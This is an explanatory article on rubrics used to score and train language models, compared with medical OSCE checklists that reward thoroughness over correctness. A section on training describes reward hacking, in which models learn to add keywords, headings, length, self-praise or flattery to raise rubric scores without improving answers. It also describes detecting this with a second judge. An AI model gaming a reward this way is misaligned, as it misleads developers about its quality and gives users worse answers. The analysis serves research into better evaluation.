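# Rubrics that reward checkable surface features instead of correctness

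## What is a rubric, and when does it reward the surface of an answer?

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work, with points for each criterion. Teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays and exams. Developers of large language models have recently adopted them to score answers that no program can mark right or wrong, such as a legal memo, a research report or a reply to a patient. A rubric can be holistic, with one overall mark, or analytic, with a separate verdict on each criterion and a total. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, favours the analytic form for open-ended tasks because it shows where an answer failed.

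Some rubric criteria are harder to check than others. A grader can quickly see whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects, but needs some knowledge to tell whether the advice about the drug is sound. If most of the points go to easy-to-check criteria, an answer can score well on vocabulary, coverage and layout while reaching the wrong conclusion.

### Scoring open-ended expert work

A grader can mark a mathematics problem by comparing the final number with the known answer, and a programming task by running the program against tests. Most expert work has no such check. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,100 law and finance questions from 182 professionals, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate a dispute and how to allocate funds. Two good answers to such a question may have hardly a sentence in common, so an answer key is of little use. Developers can ask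 people which of two answers they prefer, but Akyürek and colleagues consider these rankings coarse, noisy and hard to interpret. Their experts instead wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, 19,356 in all, and a second expert reviewed each set.

Experts may write the criteria, but a language model, called the judge, usually applies them. It receives the question, the answer and the criteria, then marks each criterion as met or not met and briefly explains why. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric scoring, sends the judge each criterion separately so that its verdict on one does not affect the next, and lets it reply that it cannot tell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) puts all the criteria into a single request. Under its instructions, an answer meets a criterion with several parts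 only if it satisfies every part. If the criterion gives examples after "such as" or "including", one example is enough, so an answer on saving electricity that mentions only LED bulbs passes a criterion that also lists thermostats and idle devices. If a criterion describes a fault, the judge reports whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good.

Some model judges are about as consistent as people at deciding whether an answer meets a rubric's criteria. On 101 PRBench tasks, the model o4-mini agreed with experts at an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.59. These figures measure only agreement on whether an answer meets the criteria as written, so a rubric full of trivial criteria could produce equal or higher ones.

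### The rubric score

The usual score is a weighted sum of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the points available:

$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points. Only positive weights count in the denominator, since they set the most points an answer can get. Rao and Callison-Burch then clip the result to between 0 and 1. In PRBench the weights run from −10 to 10. Experts reserve 8 to 10 for things the answer fails without, and 1 to 3 for optional extras.

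Suppose a patient comes to hospital with chest pain. The doctors measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, on arrival and again three hours later. Both results are normal, and under the hospital's protocol for this patient, two normal results rule out a heart attack. A doctor asks a language model what to conclude. The model replies that troponin can rise late, that two normal results don't rule out a heart attack, and that the patient needs a third test tomorrow and should come back if the pain returns.

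| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions troponin | +3 | met | 3 |
| Concludes that a heart attack is excluded because two troponin tests three hours apart were normal | +5 | not met | 0 |
| Advises the patient to come back if the pain returns | +2 | met | 2 |
| Recommends a third troponin test | −2 | met | −2 |

The positive weights add up to 10, so the score is (3 + 0 + 2 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. Without the last criterion, the score would be 0.5, even though the answer gets the one important thing wrong. This happens because points from other criteria make up for the failure, an effect called compensation.

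Other scoring rules give different scores for the same verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for each fault that an answer avoids and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under this rule, the reply above scores 5/12, or 0.42, and a blank page would score 2/12 for not recommending a third test. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, sets no minimum score, so an answer that earned no points and recommended the third test would score −20%. Rao and Callison-Burch would score the same answer 0.

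### Presence and validity criteria

"Mentions troponin" is a presence criterion. An answer meets it by containing something: a fact, a term, a disclaimer, a format. The conclusion about the two tests is a validity criterion, which an answer meets only when a claim is true or a step follows from what comes before it. Both criteria concern the same fact, but many wrong answers pass the one and fail the other:

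- "The first troponin was normal, so this is not a heart attack." The answer stops after one test.
- "Troponin was normal twice, but a heart attack is still the likeliest cause." The facts are right and the conclusion contradicts them.
- "The patient is too young for a heart attack, and troponin was normal as well." The conclusion is right, but it rests on age.
- "Order an ECG, a chest X-ray and troponin." The answer names the test and never interprets the results.

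The validity criterion separates these from a correct answer because it states both the conclusion and the reason. The judge doesn't need to know any cardiology, because it only has to compare the answer with that sentence. But the criterion checks nothing else in the answer. An answer could meet it and also recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, and the score would stay the same unless another criterion covered doses. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the usual rubric score to recall in information retrieval in *Eat Your Precision*. The score measures how much of the desired content an answer covers, and does not deduct points for false or unnecessary content that no criterion names.

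A criterion with a negative weight can still test presence rather than validity. One PRBench example penalizes an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code where that section is irrelevant, and the judge only has to look for a mention. Mahmoud and colleagues count about nine-tenths of the weight in their rubrics as presence-based, but their presence-based class includes specific assertions and would include the troponin conclusion. Part of that nine-tenths would therefore count as validity under the definition above.

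A scale can also score omissions differently from errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does this on three of its five dimensions. An answer earns a criterion's full points for meeting it, half for partial success where the criterion allows it, and nothing for an omission, but loses half the points for an error. On such a scale, an answer that called troponin a liver enzyme would lose points, while one that left troponin out would gain none. The criterion "Mentions troponin" would instead give the wrong answer the higher score.

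### What the score is meant to measure

Educational measurement has had names for these problems for decades. A construct is the characteristic that a test aims to measure. *Twelve tips for introducing the concept of validity argument in assessment*, a guide for people who train medical teachers, gives the example of the ability to solve clinical problems and notes that nobody can detect such a characteristic directly. For a medical rubric, the construct might be what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls appropriateness, meaning whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular user. For example, an appropriate answer might state an emergency referral clearly rather than leave it hard to find in the text.

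In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described two major threats to the meaning of a score. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, which is the quality it is meant to measure. A driving test with only written questions would do this. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading skill that poor readers get scores below what they know. Scores can also be too high, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

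Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing wrote a 2004 article on construct-irrelevant variance in high-stakes testing. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) draw on it and on Messick to examine rubrics for AI in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They measure irrelevant variance as the share of a rubric's weight given to criteria that have background relevance or no relevance. They measure underrepresentation by comparing how the weight is spread across the task's objectives with how important each objective is.

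A rubric that only checks whether an answer mentions certain terms usually has both faults. Suppose one answer to the chest pain question reads "Two normal blood tests three hours apart rule out a heart attack", and another lists troponin among a dozen tests without interpreting any. A strict judge gives the points for mentioning troponin to the list but not to the correct answer, which never uses the word. This difference in scores comes from vocabulary, so it is construct-irrelevant variance. If no criterion covers the interpretation of the results, the rubric also omits the skill the question was meant to test. The two faults worsen each other because the score is a fraction of a fixed total, so every point for a word makes the points for reasoning count for less.

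What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick calls the matter tricky and contentious. Skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, a clear layout or a safety warning may deserve points in advice to a patient but not in a test of diagnostic reasoning. So a presence criterion is not a mistake in itself, because sometimes the reader needs the mention.

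Aich and colleagues call a rubric hackable when an answer could easily reach the top score by inflating proxies such as length, the number of items or repeated keywords. In their example, a recommendation gets five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for listing at least ten disadvantages, with no check on relevance or duplication. They contrast it with a rubric for five study tips, where each tip earns its point only if it differs from the others and comes with a concrete example of how to apply it. That rubric makes padding harder but still doesn't check whether the tips work.

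### From measuring models to training them

Developers now use the same kind of score to rank models and to train them. Akyürek and colleagues used it to compare 20 models on PRBench, and *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that it can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as the scoring rule in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each, based on a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then wrote 16 answers per question for the judge to score. In the variant that adds up the verdicts, an essential criterion had a weight of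 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.8. The usual reward for a mathematics problem, one point for the right final answer, is a rubric with a single criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues compare the method with training on a judge's direct overall rating. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, they report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The gain is much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, but the two tests also differ in subject.

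A flawed criterion does limited damage when a rubric is used only to rank models. If "mentions troponin" carries too much weight, every model that mentions troponin gains the same few points, and the order may not change. The models also haven't been trained on the rubric, so they haven't learned to exploit it. When the rubric is used for training, each update favours the answers that scored best, including those that scored well only because of the flaw. Over thousands of questions, the model can learn to add phrases, headings and lists that earn points because of the flaw. Raising the score this way without improving the answers, or while making them worse, is reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone among the forms that developers have already reported.

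One way to detect reward hacking is to score the model repeatedly during training with two judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, using the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger one. Reward hacking makes the two score curves diverge, whereas a judge that always scores slightly too high shifts its curve by a constant amount. Both judges apply criteria from the same rubric, so the comparison can miss faults in the criteria. Ryu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 choose between answers on overall quality without seeing any rubric. After training on the usual rubric score, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covered more of the medical criteria, but its answers won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model's answers.

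## Why do rubrics drift toward what is easy to check?

Few designers intend to reward keywords, but they want markers to agree with each other and a cheap model to grade thousands of answers. Both aims make it easier to keep a criterion that checks whether an answer mentions something than one that checks whether its conclusion is correct.

### Agreement between markers

To make scores consistent, a designer can have two markers grade the same answers and then drop the criteria on which they often disagree. Suppose a designer does this with ten criteria for the chest pain question and keeps only those with at least 90% agreement:

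| Criterion | Weight | Agreement | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions troponin | 2 | 99% | yes |
| Mentions an ECG | 2 | 98% | yes |
| States that both results were normal | 2 | 97% | yes |
| Gives the three-hour interval | 2 | 96% | yes |
| Lists two other causes of chest pain | 2 | 94% | yes |
| Advises the patient to return if the pain does | 2 | 95% | yes |
| Includes a disclaimer | 2 | 97% | yes |
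| Uses headings or bullet points | 2 | 98% | yes |
| Draws the right conclusion from the results | 5 | 78% | no |
| Supports the conclusion with sound reasons | 5 | 71% | no |

Before the filter, the weights add up to 26. A wrong answer meets the first eight criteria but concludes that the patient is probably having a heart attack, and it scores 16/26, or 0.62. A correct answer reads "Two normal troponin tests three hours apart rule out a heart attack." It meets three of the first eight criteria and both of the last two, so it also scores 16/26. After the filter, the weights add up to 16, and the wrong answer scores 1.0 while the correct one scores 6/16, or 0.38. Average agreement rises from 92% to 97%, so the rubric has improved by that measure.

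The markers disagree about the last two criteria because some answers hedge or reach the conclusion by partly sound reasoning, and scoring those answers takes medical knowledge. The designer could instead rewrite the ninth criterion to say that the two normal test results rule out a heart attack, which states both the conclusion and the reason for it. Markers would probably agree on that almost as often as they agree on whether an answer mentions something. But writing such a criterion takes an expert's time, and it works only if the question has a settled answer.

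Wanting graders to agree also affects the choice of grading scale. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria and compares two scales for grading answers against them. It measures how well model judges match human experts by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the judge's accuracy over the possible verdicts. The judges scored 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied) and 0.72 to 0.76 with only two. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating answers any better. Some of the gain is expected, since two options leave less room for disagreement than three. Yes-or-no verdicts also work better for checking whether an answer mentions something than for judging an argument, which can be partly sound.

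Designers can also choose questions that graders are likely to agree on. For *ProfBench*, a set of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) told experts to write questions that do not necessarily need creative answers, because they consider originality hard to measure objectively. Their annotators agreed on a sample of verdicts with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of 0.91. The choice of questions may explain part of that agreement.

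### Rules for writing criteria

Benchmarks usually give their experts written rules. Akyürek and colleagues required each PRBench criterion to be atomic (covering "exactly one distinct aspect"), objective (so that "a majority of readers should agree" on the verdict), and self-contained (so that a grader could apply it without looking anything up). Reviewers for Wang and colleagues checked that each criterion allowed a yes-or-no verdict and did not overlap with others. Sharma and colleagues describe their criteria as checking "specific content presence rather than holistic impressions", which they expect to reduce the judge's bias toward long answers.

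These rules are useful because an atomic criterion shows exactly what an answer lacks, and a judge without expertise can apply a self-contained one. None of the rules forbids validity criteria, and the PRBench rules also require each criterion to be correct. Akyürek and colleagues' rule that criteria "always check the presence" of a characteristic concerns wording. It means that a criterion should describe a fault as present rather than a virtue as absent.

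Requiring atomic criteria can still separate a conclusion from the reason for it. For example, a strict editor might divide "Concludes that a heart attack is excluded because two troponin tests three hours apart were normal" into "States that two troponin tests were normal" and "Concludes that a heart attack is excluded". Neither new criterion requires the answer to base its conclusion on the tests. An answer that rules out a heart attack because the patient is young, and adds that both troponin tests were normal, would fail the original criterion but pass both new ones.

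It is harder to check whether one step follows from another when each criterion must stand alone. The ProfBench judge sees only the answer and one criterion. In one physics task, a reviewer objected that several criteria relied on variables or results from earlier ones, and asked the expert to restate everything in each. Under that rule, an expert can write a criterion that states the correct matrix, but can't easily write "the matrix follows from the previous step".

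The choice of experts may matter too. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong science or engineering background and skill in designing tasks, rather than a specialist in each question's subject. The writers chose subjects they knew, but a well-read generalist can probably list the topics a report should cover more easily than decide what it should conclude.

### What a cheap judge can do

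Training requires many verdicts. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics for about 110,000 questions, and the average medical question has more than 30 criteria. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each question, so the average medical question needed over 240 verdicts each time it came up. Li, Zhao and colleagues rejected a judge with 235 billion parameters as too slow and used one with 120 billion. Judges differ even more in price than in speed. Wang and colleagues report that running their judge evaluation cost $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.50 with the open model gpt-oss-120b on low effort, which performed only 1.5 points worse.

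In ProfBench, model judges generally did best on extraction criteria, which check whether an answer contains a particular piece of information. They did worse on reasoning and worst on style, even though layout is a surface feature. Wang and colleagues explain that an extraction criterion usually concerns one passage, whereas a style criterion such as "all values to two decimal places" concerns the whole answer. One judge failed a chemistry answer for not naming diethyl ether as the solvent of a reaction, although the answer had named it at the start as the solvent for every step. An argument is also often spread across an answer, so a designer who depends on a cheap judge has a reason to prefer criteria that a single sentence can satisfy.

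When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a study or a policy, the judge's agreement with humans rose by one to three points on the two-verdict scale. When they had a language model elaborate the criteria instead, agreement fell by about 20 points. The short examples make a criterion clearer, but they also bring it closer to a list of keywords.

### Rubrics written from a reference answer

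Expert rubrics take a long time to write. A ProfBench task took 10 to 20 hours, and the 101 questions in ResearchRubrics took over 2,800 hours. Many developers therefore extract criteria from an existing text. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark that draws criteria for 21,400 research questions from survey papers and adds some from a model's own knowledge. An answer's score is the share of criteria it meets, so the score measures how much of the survey's content reappears in the answer.

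Li and colleagues generate their rubrics in three stages. In the first, a language model is given the question and a reference answer and writes 3 to 25 criteria with weights of up to 10. The instructions describe the reference as "authoritative context" and require criteria to be "directly checkable against a candidate's response". If the reference contains safety notes or formatting that the question did not ask for, the model must write criteria that enforce them.

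In the second stage, a model merges rubrics that several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote for the same question. It may combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, and if their weights differ, it keeps the higher one. It must also replace vague words such as "good" and "appropriate" with something observable. A judge can't apply "appropriate" consistently, but a medical rubric may need to measure whether advice is appropriate.

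In the third stage, a model compares two answers from the top of the existing ranking and writes stricter criteria that the better answer should pass and the other should fail. Suggested checks in the instructions include "Mentions specific limitation Z" and "Follows format X exactly". The new criteria therefore separate answers that the old criteria already favoured.

One published rubric concerns a patient whose foot turns red when it is on the floor after ankle surgery. It has 30 criteria worth 228 points. The last five, which probably come from the third stage, are worth 42 points and require the exact phrases "dependent rubor" and "vasomotor instability", a disclaimer with a fixed sentence, a heading titled "What to Expect Next", and a numbered list with bold headings. The cautious merging also left near-duplicates, so an answer that lists warning signs earns 10 points under one criterion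 and 9 under another.

Another rubric turns unnecessary steps in the reference answer into requirements. The question asks how many outcomes are possible when a player turns over two of 26 cards, and it has four answer options. The expected answer is 26 × 25 = 650. Four criteria, worth 25 of 124 points, also require the response to mention the unordered count, 325, which is not one of the options. A student who solves the problem by multiplying 26 by 25 but doesn't mention the unordered count loses all 25 points.

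Training on these rubrics improved models even though many of the criteria were superficial. Each added stage of the procedure raised the HealthBench score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 60.9 with simple one-model rubrics to 66.2 with all stages. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so part of this gain could come from getting better at meeting criteria. But after further training, the model also scored 58.5% on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, compared with 51.1% for the official version of the same model.

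### Errors that nobody can list

An expert can list what a good reply about two troponin tests should contain, but nobody can list every mistake a reply might contain. Possible mistakes include misreading the units, confusing troponin with another protein, recommending a dangerous drug or sending home a patient with a collapsed lung. Criteria with negative weights help with the mistakes their writer foresaw. A broad criterion, such as "Contains a factual error", would cover the rest, but it would not be self-contained because the judge would need to know the medicine.

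Judges also handle negative criteria badly. When Li and colleagues added penalties for pitfalls to the training reward, the model scored 63.2 on HealthBench, versus 66.2 without them. They attribute the lower score to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria, and use only positive ones. That choice is reasonable given their results, but it leaves a rubric that lists only things to include or do.

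### Examples from published rubrics

The table below sorts criteria from RubricHub, PRBench, ResearchRubrics and ProfBench into presence and validity criteria.

| Criterion, shortened | Source | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the exact phrase "dependent rubor" and defines it | Li and colleagues | presence | The same explanation in plain words fails |
| Ends with a line that starts with "Answer:" and gives a length | Li and colleagues | presence | Any number passes |
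| Gives the length as 6 cm | Li and colleagues | validity | Only the right result passes |
| Gives at least three numerical early-warning triggers for a bank | Akyürek and colleagues | presence | Three badly chosen numbers could pass |
| Says to use same-day borrowing first and longer loans only if still needed | Akyürek and colleagues | validity | The reverse order fails |
| Mentions a treatment's side effects or costs | Sharma and colleagues | presence | A mention is enough |
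| States that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments | Wang and colleagues | presence | The answer need not use the fact |
| Gives the pH as 9.05 ± 0.05 | Wang and colleagues | validity | Only the right result passes |

The two criteria about a length come from the same geometry problem, and each is worth 10 points. The vaccine criterion is ProfBench's example of a reasoning criterion. Wang and colleagues class 62.9% of their criteria as reasoning, but a criterion with that label may still require only a statement.

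### The education critics

Teachers argued about these problems long before language models. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, the education researcher Royce Sadler (2009) describes two difficulties with fixing criteria in advance. Work can be excellent as a whole but do poorly on the separate criteria, or the reverse. A marker may also notice something important that is not on the list. Ignoring it distorts the grade, but counting it breaks the promise to grade the student on the listed criteria. Sadler prefers markers to judge the whole first and then explain the judgment using whatever criteria turn out to matter.

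Linda Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, accepts that standardized writing tests make scoring more reliable and comparison easier, but she worries that pupils learn to satisfy the rubric, and that an essay that complies with it can score well even if it has little substance. *New Standards and Opportunities*, an article on writing instruction, says that in traditional assessment "the elements that are quantifiable become those that are valued".

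The testing specialist James Popham was friendlier to rubrics. In a 1997 article he defended them as a teaching aid but criticized those whose criteria fit a single task instead of the skill behind it, and those too long for teachers to use. He recommended three to five criteria. ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* also reports his argument that standardized testing fails when it becomes the curriculum. A rubric likewise becomes the curriculum when developers train a model on its scores.

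One argument for explicit criteria is fairness. If a marker judges the whole work by feel, students can't know in advance what counts, and another marker may give a different grade for reasons that neither can state. Explicit criteria also save time. The law professor Deborah Borman describes rubrics as a way for teachers to articulate their judgment and ease the burden of grading, though she notes that they require rigid, standardized criteria. Explicit criteria also give more detailed feedback than a single mark. When Akyürek and colleagues grouped their criteria by the ability each one tests, they found a gap that an overall mark would have hidden, with GPT-5 scoring 0.64 on a cluster about corporate and international tax law and Grok-4 scoring 0.16.

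*RubricRAG* (2026) also offers some evidence against Popham's objection to task-specific criteria. It tested how well expert rubrics with different levels of detail could tell human-written answers from deliberately poor ones, and the rubrics written for the particular question did best. However, a model working under randomly chosen rubrics wrote the poor answers, so many of them may have missed the topic altogether. A list of expected content would catch those answers, but it might not catch a fluent answer on the right topic with the wrong conclusion, which is the case that worries Sadler and Mabry.

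Sadler's objection is the hardest to answer, because no list written in advance can contain what its writer did not think of. But his alternative needs a marker whose overall judgment we can trust, and a cheap model judge often lacks the knowledge for that. Mabry's objection depends more on which criteria the designer chooses. The designer can require the conclusion and the reason for it as explicitly as a heading.

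### When the checkable answer is the correct one

Some criteria are easy to check and hard to meet without doing the work. In a ProfBench chemistry task, a chemist adds 0.5 M sodium hydroxide to 100 mL of a mixture of 0.5 M acetic acid and 0.1 M formic acid. One criterion requires the pH at the point where both acids are neutralized to be 9.05 ± 0.05, so the judge only has to compare two numbers.

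To get there, an answer has to work out that the mixture contains 0.06 moles of acid, which takes 120 mL of sodium hydroxide to neutralize. The total volume is then 220 mL, so the concentrations of acetate and formate are about 0.227 M and 0.045 M. Both react slightly with water and release hydroxide. With $K_b$ as the constant for each reaction, the hydroxide concentration is

$$[\mathrm{OH^-}] \approx \sqrt{K_{b,\text{acetate}}\,(0.227) + K_{b,\text{formate}}\,(0.045)} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{M}$$

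This gives a pH of about 9.05. Because the tolerance is narrow, this one number tests several steps. Someone fails the criterion if they assume that a neutralized solution must have a pH of 7, or if they forget that adding 120 mL dilutes the mixture, a mistake that gives about 9.23.

Checking the number works because the question doesn't contain it and the likely mistakes lead to different numbers. The check is less reliable for the card problem, because a model can pick 650 from four options without any reasoning. The expert must also have calculated the number correctly, or the rubric will penalize every correct answer.

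Many professional questions have no numerical answer to check. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether to settle a case, and a criterion that demands one decision would penalize a defensible answer. An expert can sometimes name the facts that should determine the decision and say which option each one supports. When even that is disputed, the easiest way to write a rubric that markers will agree on is to list the topics an answer should mention.

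## What did medical examinations learn from checklists that reward thoroughness?

Medical schools have long used lists of expected actions to score how students question and examine a patient. Schools can check such a list by giving the same test to students, junior doctors and experienced physicians to see whether scores rise with experience, but in some cases the experienced physicians scored worst.

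### How the examination works

The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) dates from the 1970s. Candidates rotate through timed stations, each with its own task, such as finding out why a patient has a headache. The patient is usually an actor with a script, known as a standardized patient, so every candidate meets the same case. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, describe a version at a medical college in Medina with ten six-minute stations. At most stations, an examiner ticked off checklist items during the performance and then gave a global rating, a single mark from 1 to 5 for the whole performance.

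Most items on a traditional checklist are presence criteria. A candidate gets the point for asking when the pain began, however they use the answer. Chumley's *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* (2008) explains that such items are common because experts vary widely in what they would ask a particular patient, and the checklist ends up with only the items on which everyone agrees. Many of these, such as asking which medicines the patient takes, suit any patient, so a student can earn the points without knowing anything about the disease.

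### Why an expert can score badly

Beginners tend to gather as much information as they can before looking for a diagnosis, while experts notice a few telling signs early and ask mainly the questions that will settle it. Suppose a patient has sudden, tearing chest pain, and the checklist has 20 items worth one point each, including one for the diagnosis. An experienced doctor asks six of the listed questions, measures the blood pressure in both arms, and correctly suspects a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. The doctor gets 8 points, while a student who completes 17 of the items but diagnoses heartburn gets 17.

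A checklist can also give two students the same credit when one reasons better than the other. In Chumley's example, two students see a patient with a headache, and both ask about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggested migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. A physician watching could tell the difference, but both get the same points.

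The best-known evidence comes from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), which used two psychiatry stations. According to the summary in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023), experienced physicians scored significantly lower on the checklists than residents (doctors in specialist training) and clinical clerks (medical students on placements). The physicians scored significantly higher than both groups on broader ratings of the performance. These higher ratings make it unlikely that the physicians simply interviewed badly, although raters who could see a candidate's age may have favoured the older doctors.

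Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for what the checklists had missed. They filmed 14 clerks, 14 residents and 14 family physicians in two interviews each and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. Much of the rest was explanations, summaries and expressions of empathy, which earn no credit on a list of questions. The researchers recommended rewarding these too, but only summarizing differed significantly between the groups. Other signs of expertise, such as the order of the questions, were too subtle to tally.

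An examiner can instead judge the performance as a whole. In an examination reported in 1996, examiners scored 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 others, at the same eight stations, with one global rating per station. The examiners who gave global ratings had not filled in a checklist first, so it could not influence them. Examiners agreed with each other equally well under both methods, which gives little support to the usual worry that they will disagree when judging the whole performance. Both kinds of score also correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. However, all 96 students were still in their preclinical years, so the comparison could not show which method identifies experts.

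In 1996, 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training performed procedures on models at eight stations. Their checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in their level of training. Adding a global rating from the same examiner raised this to 71%, so the rating captured some differences that the checklist missed.

### Items that separate one diagnosis from another

A designer can also keep the checklist and change what is on it. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) started with six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked out the items that help a doctor choose between competing diagnoses. In the chest pain example, smoking raises the risk of both a torn aorta and a heart attack, so asking about it does little to distinguish them. But a difference in blood pressure between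 the arms points to a torn aorta.

The researchers then compared the scores of 155 fourth-year students on the full lists with their scores on the selected items alone:

| Measure | Full checklist | Selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the standardized patients' scoring (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

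Item discrimination is how well an item separates students who do well overall from those who do badly. Internal consistency is how similarly the items rank students, and generalizability is how well the ranking would hold with other cases. Shortening a test usually makes it less reliable because it leaves fewer observations, but here every measure improved. The gain in generalizability was small, though, and none of these measures directly shows that the students with higher scores reasoned better.

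Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, which adds variance to the scores that is unrelated to the skill being tested (construct-irrelevant variance). They also found no significant difference in how relevant raters considered the two kinds of item, so a designer who relied only on experts' relevance ratings would probably have kept the weaker items.

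Checklist length alone doesn't seem to explain the problem, at least when physicians do the scoring. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) had 57 emergency physicians score four filmed performances. Each physician used two 20-item checklists and two 40-item checklists, with the longer ones adding 20 less important items to the same 20 core items. On the core items, the physicians agreed with an expert panel 85.6% of the time with the short lists and 84.5% with the long ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standardized patients in Yudkowsky and colleagues' examination may have had more trouble with long lists because they had to act as well as score.

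### Where checklists do track expertise

Two psychiatry stations are limited evidence for a general rule. In 2019, Wood and Pugh, two medical educators in Ottawa, reported results from 27 stations that tested internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. Ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one station. However, even the most senior residents were still in training and may not have learned the shortcuts of a physician with decades of practice.

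Checklists also work well when the task requires every step. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) asked 45 doctors to take ultrasound images of the same healthy man's heart. National guidelines specify which images a full examination includes. An expert who did not know which doctor had taken the images graded them from 1 to 5 on points such as anatomy and machine settings, and gave 0 for anything missing. The median score out of 440 was 110 for interns, 264 for cardiology residents and 307 for consultants. The consultants were also the fastest, taking a median of 17 minutes, compared with 35 for the interns.

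This checklist differs from the psychiatry checklists because completeness is part of a good heart scan, and each item measures an image's quality as well as whether it exists. When a second expert graded ten of the scans, agreement was still higher on the checklist total (0.95) than on the global rating (0.61), where 1 is perfect agreement.

A systematic review of 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks was also fairly favourable to checklists. Checklist scores correlated with global ratings at 0.76 on average, and examiners agreed with each other about equally well using either method. Global ratings were more consistent across stations, at 0.80 against 0.69 for checklists. Twenty-two of the studies covered surgery, where many tasks have steps that every surgeon must complete.

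High correlations can also come from the design of an examination. Mahmoud found a correlation of 0.858 between checklist scores and ratings of broad areas such as empathy and knowledge, but the same examiner gave each student both scores. Khan and Khan used the same design, and the proportion of variation that the two scores shared ranged from 0.35 to 0.87 across stations. The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where the average checklist score was 98%, which left few differences for the ratings to match. Two history-taking stations in the second examination also had low figures, 0.40 and 0.45, although one in the first reached 0.85.

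Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, think that critics often have an outdated checklist in mind. In the final-year examination at Leeds, examiners can distinguish between doing something and doing it well. For example, exploring a patient's history of falls and risk of pressure ulcers earns 1 point if adequate and 4 if good, whereas adequate hand hygiene earns 2. When Homer and colleagues rescored the examination with simpler, equal weights, reliability barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, but the pass/fail decision changed for eight candidates, an estimated 30% of those near the pass mark.

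### Candidates and essays that adapt to the scoring

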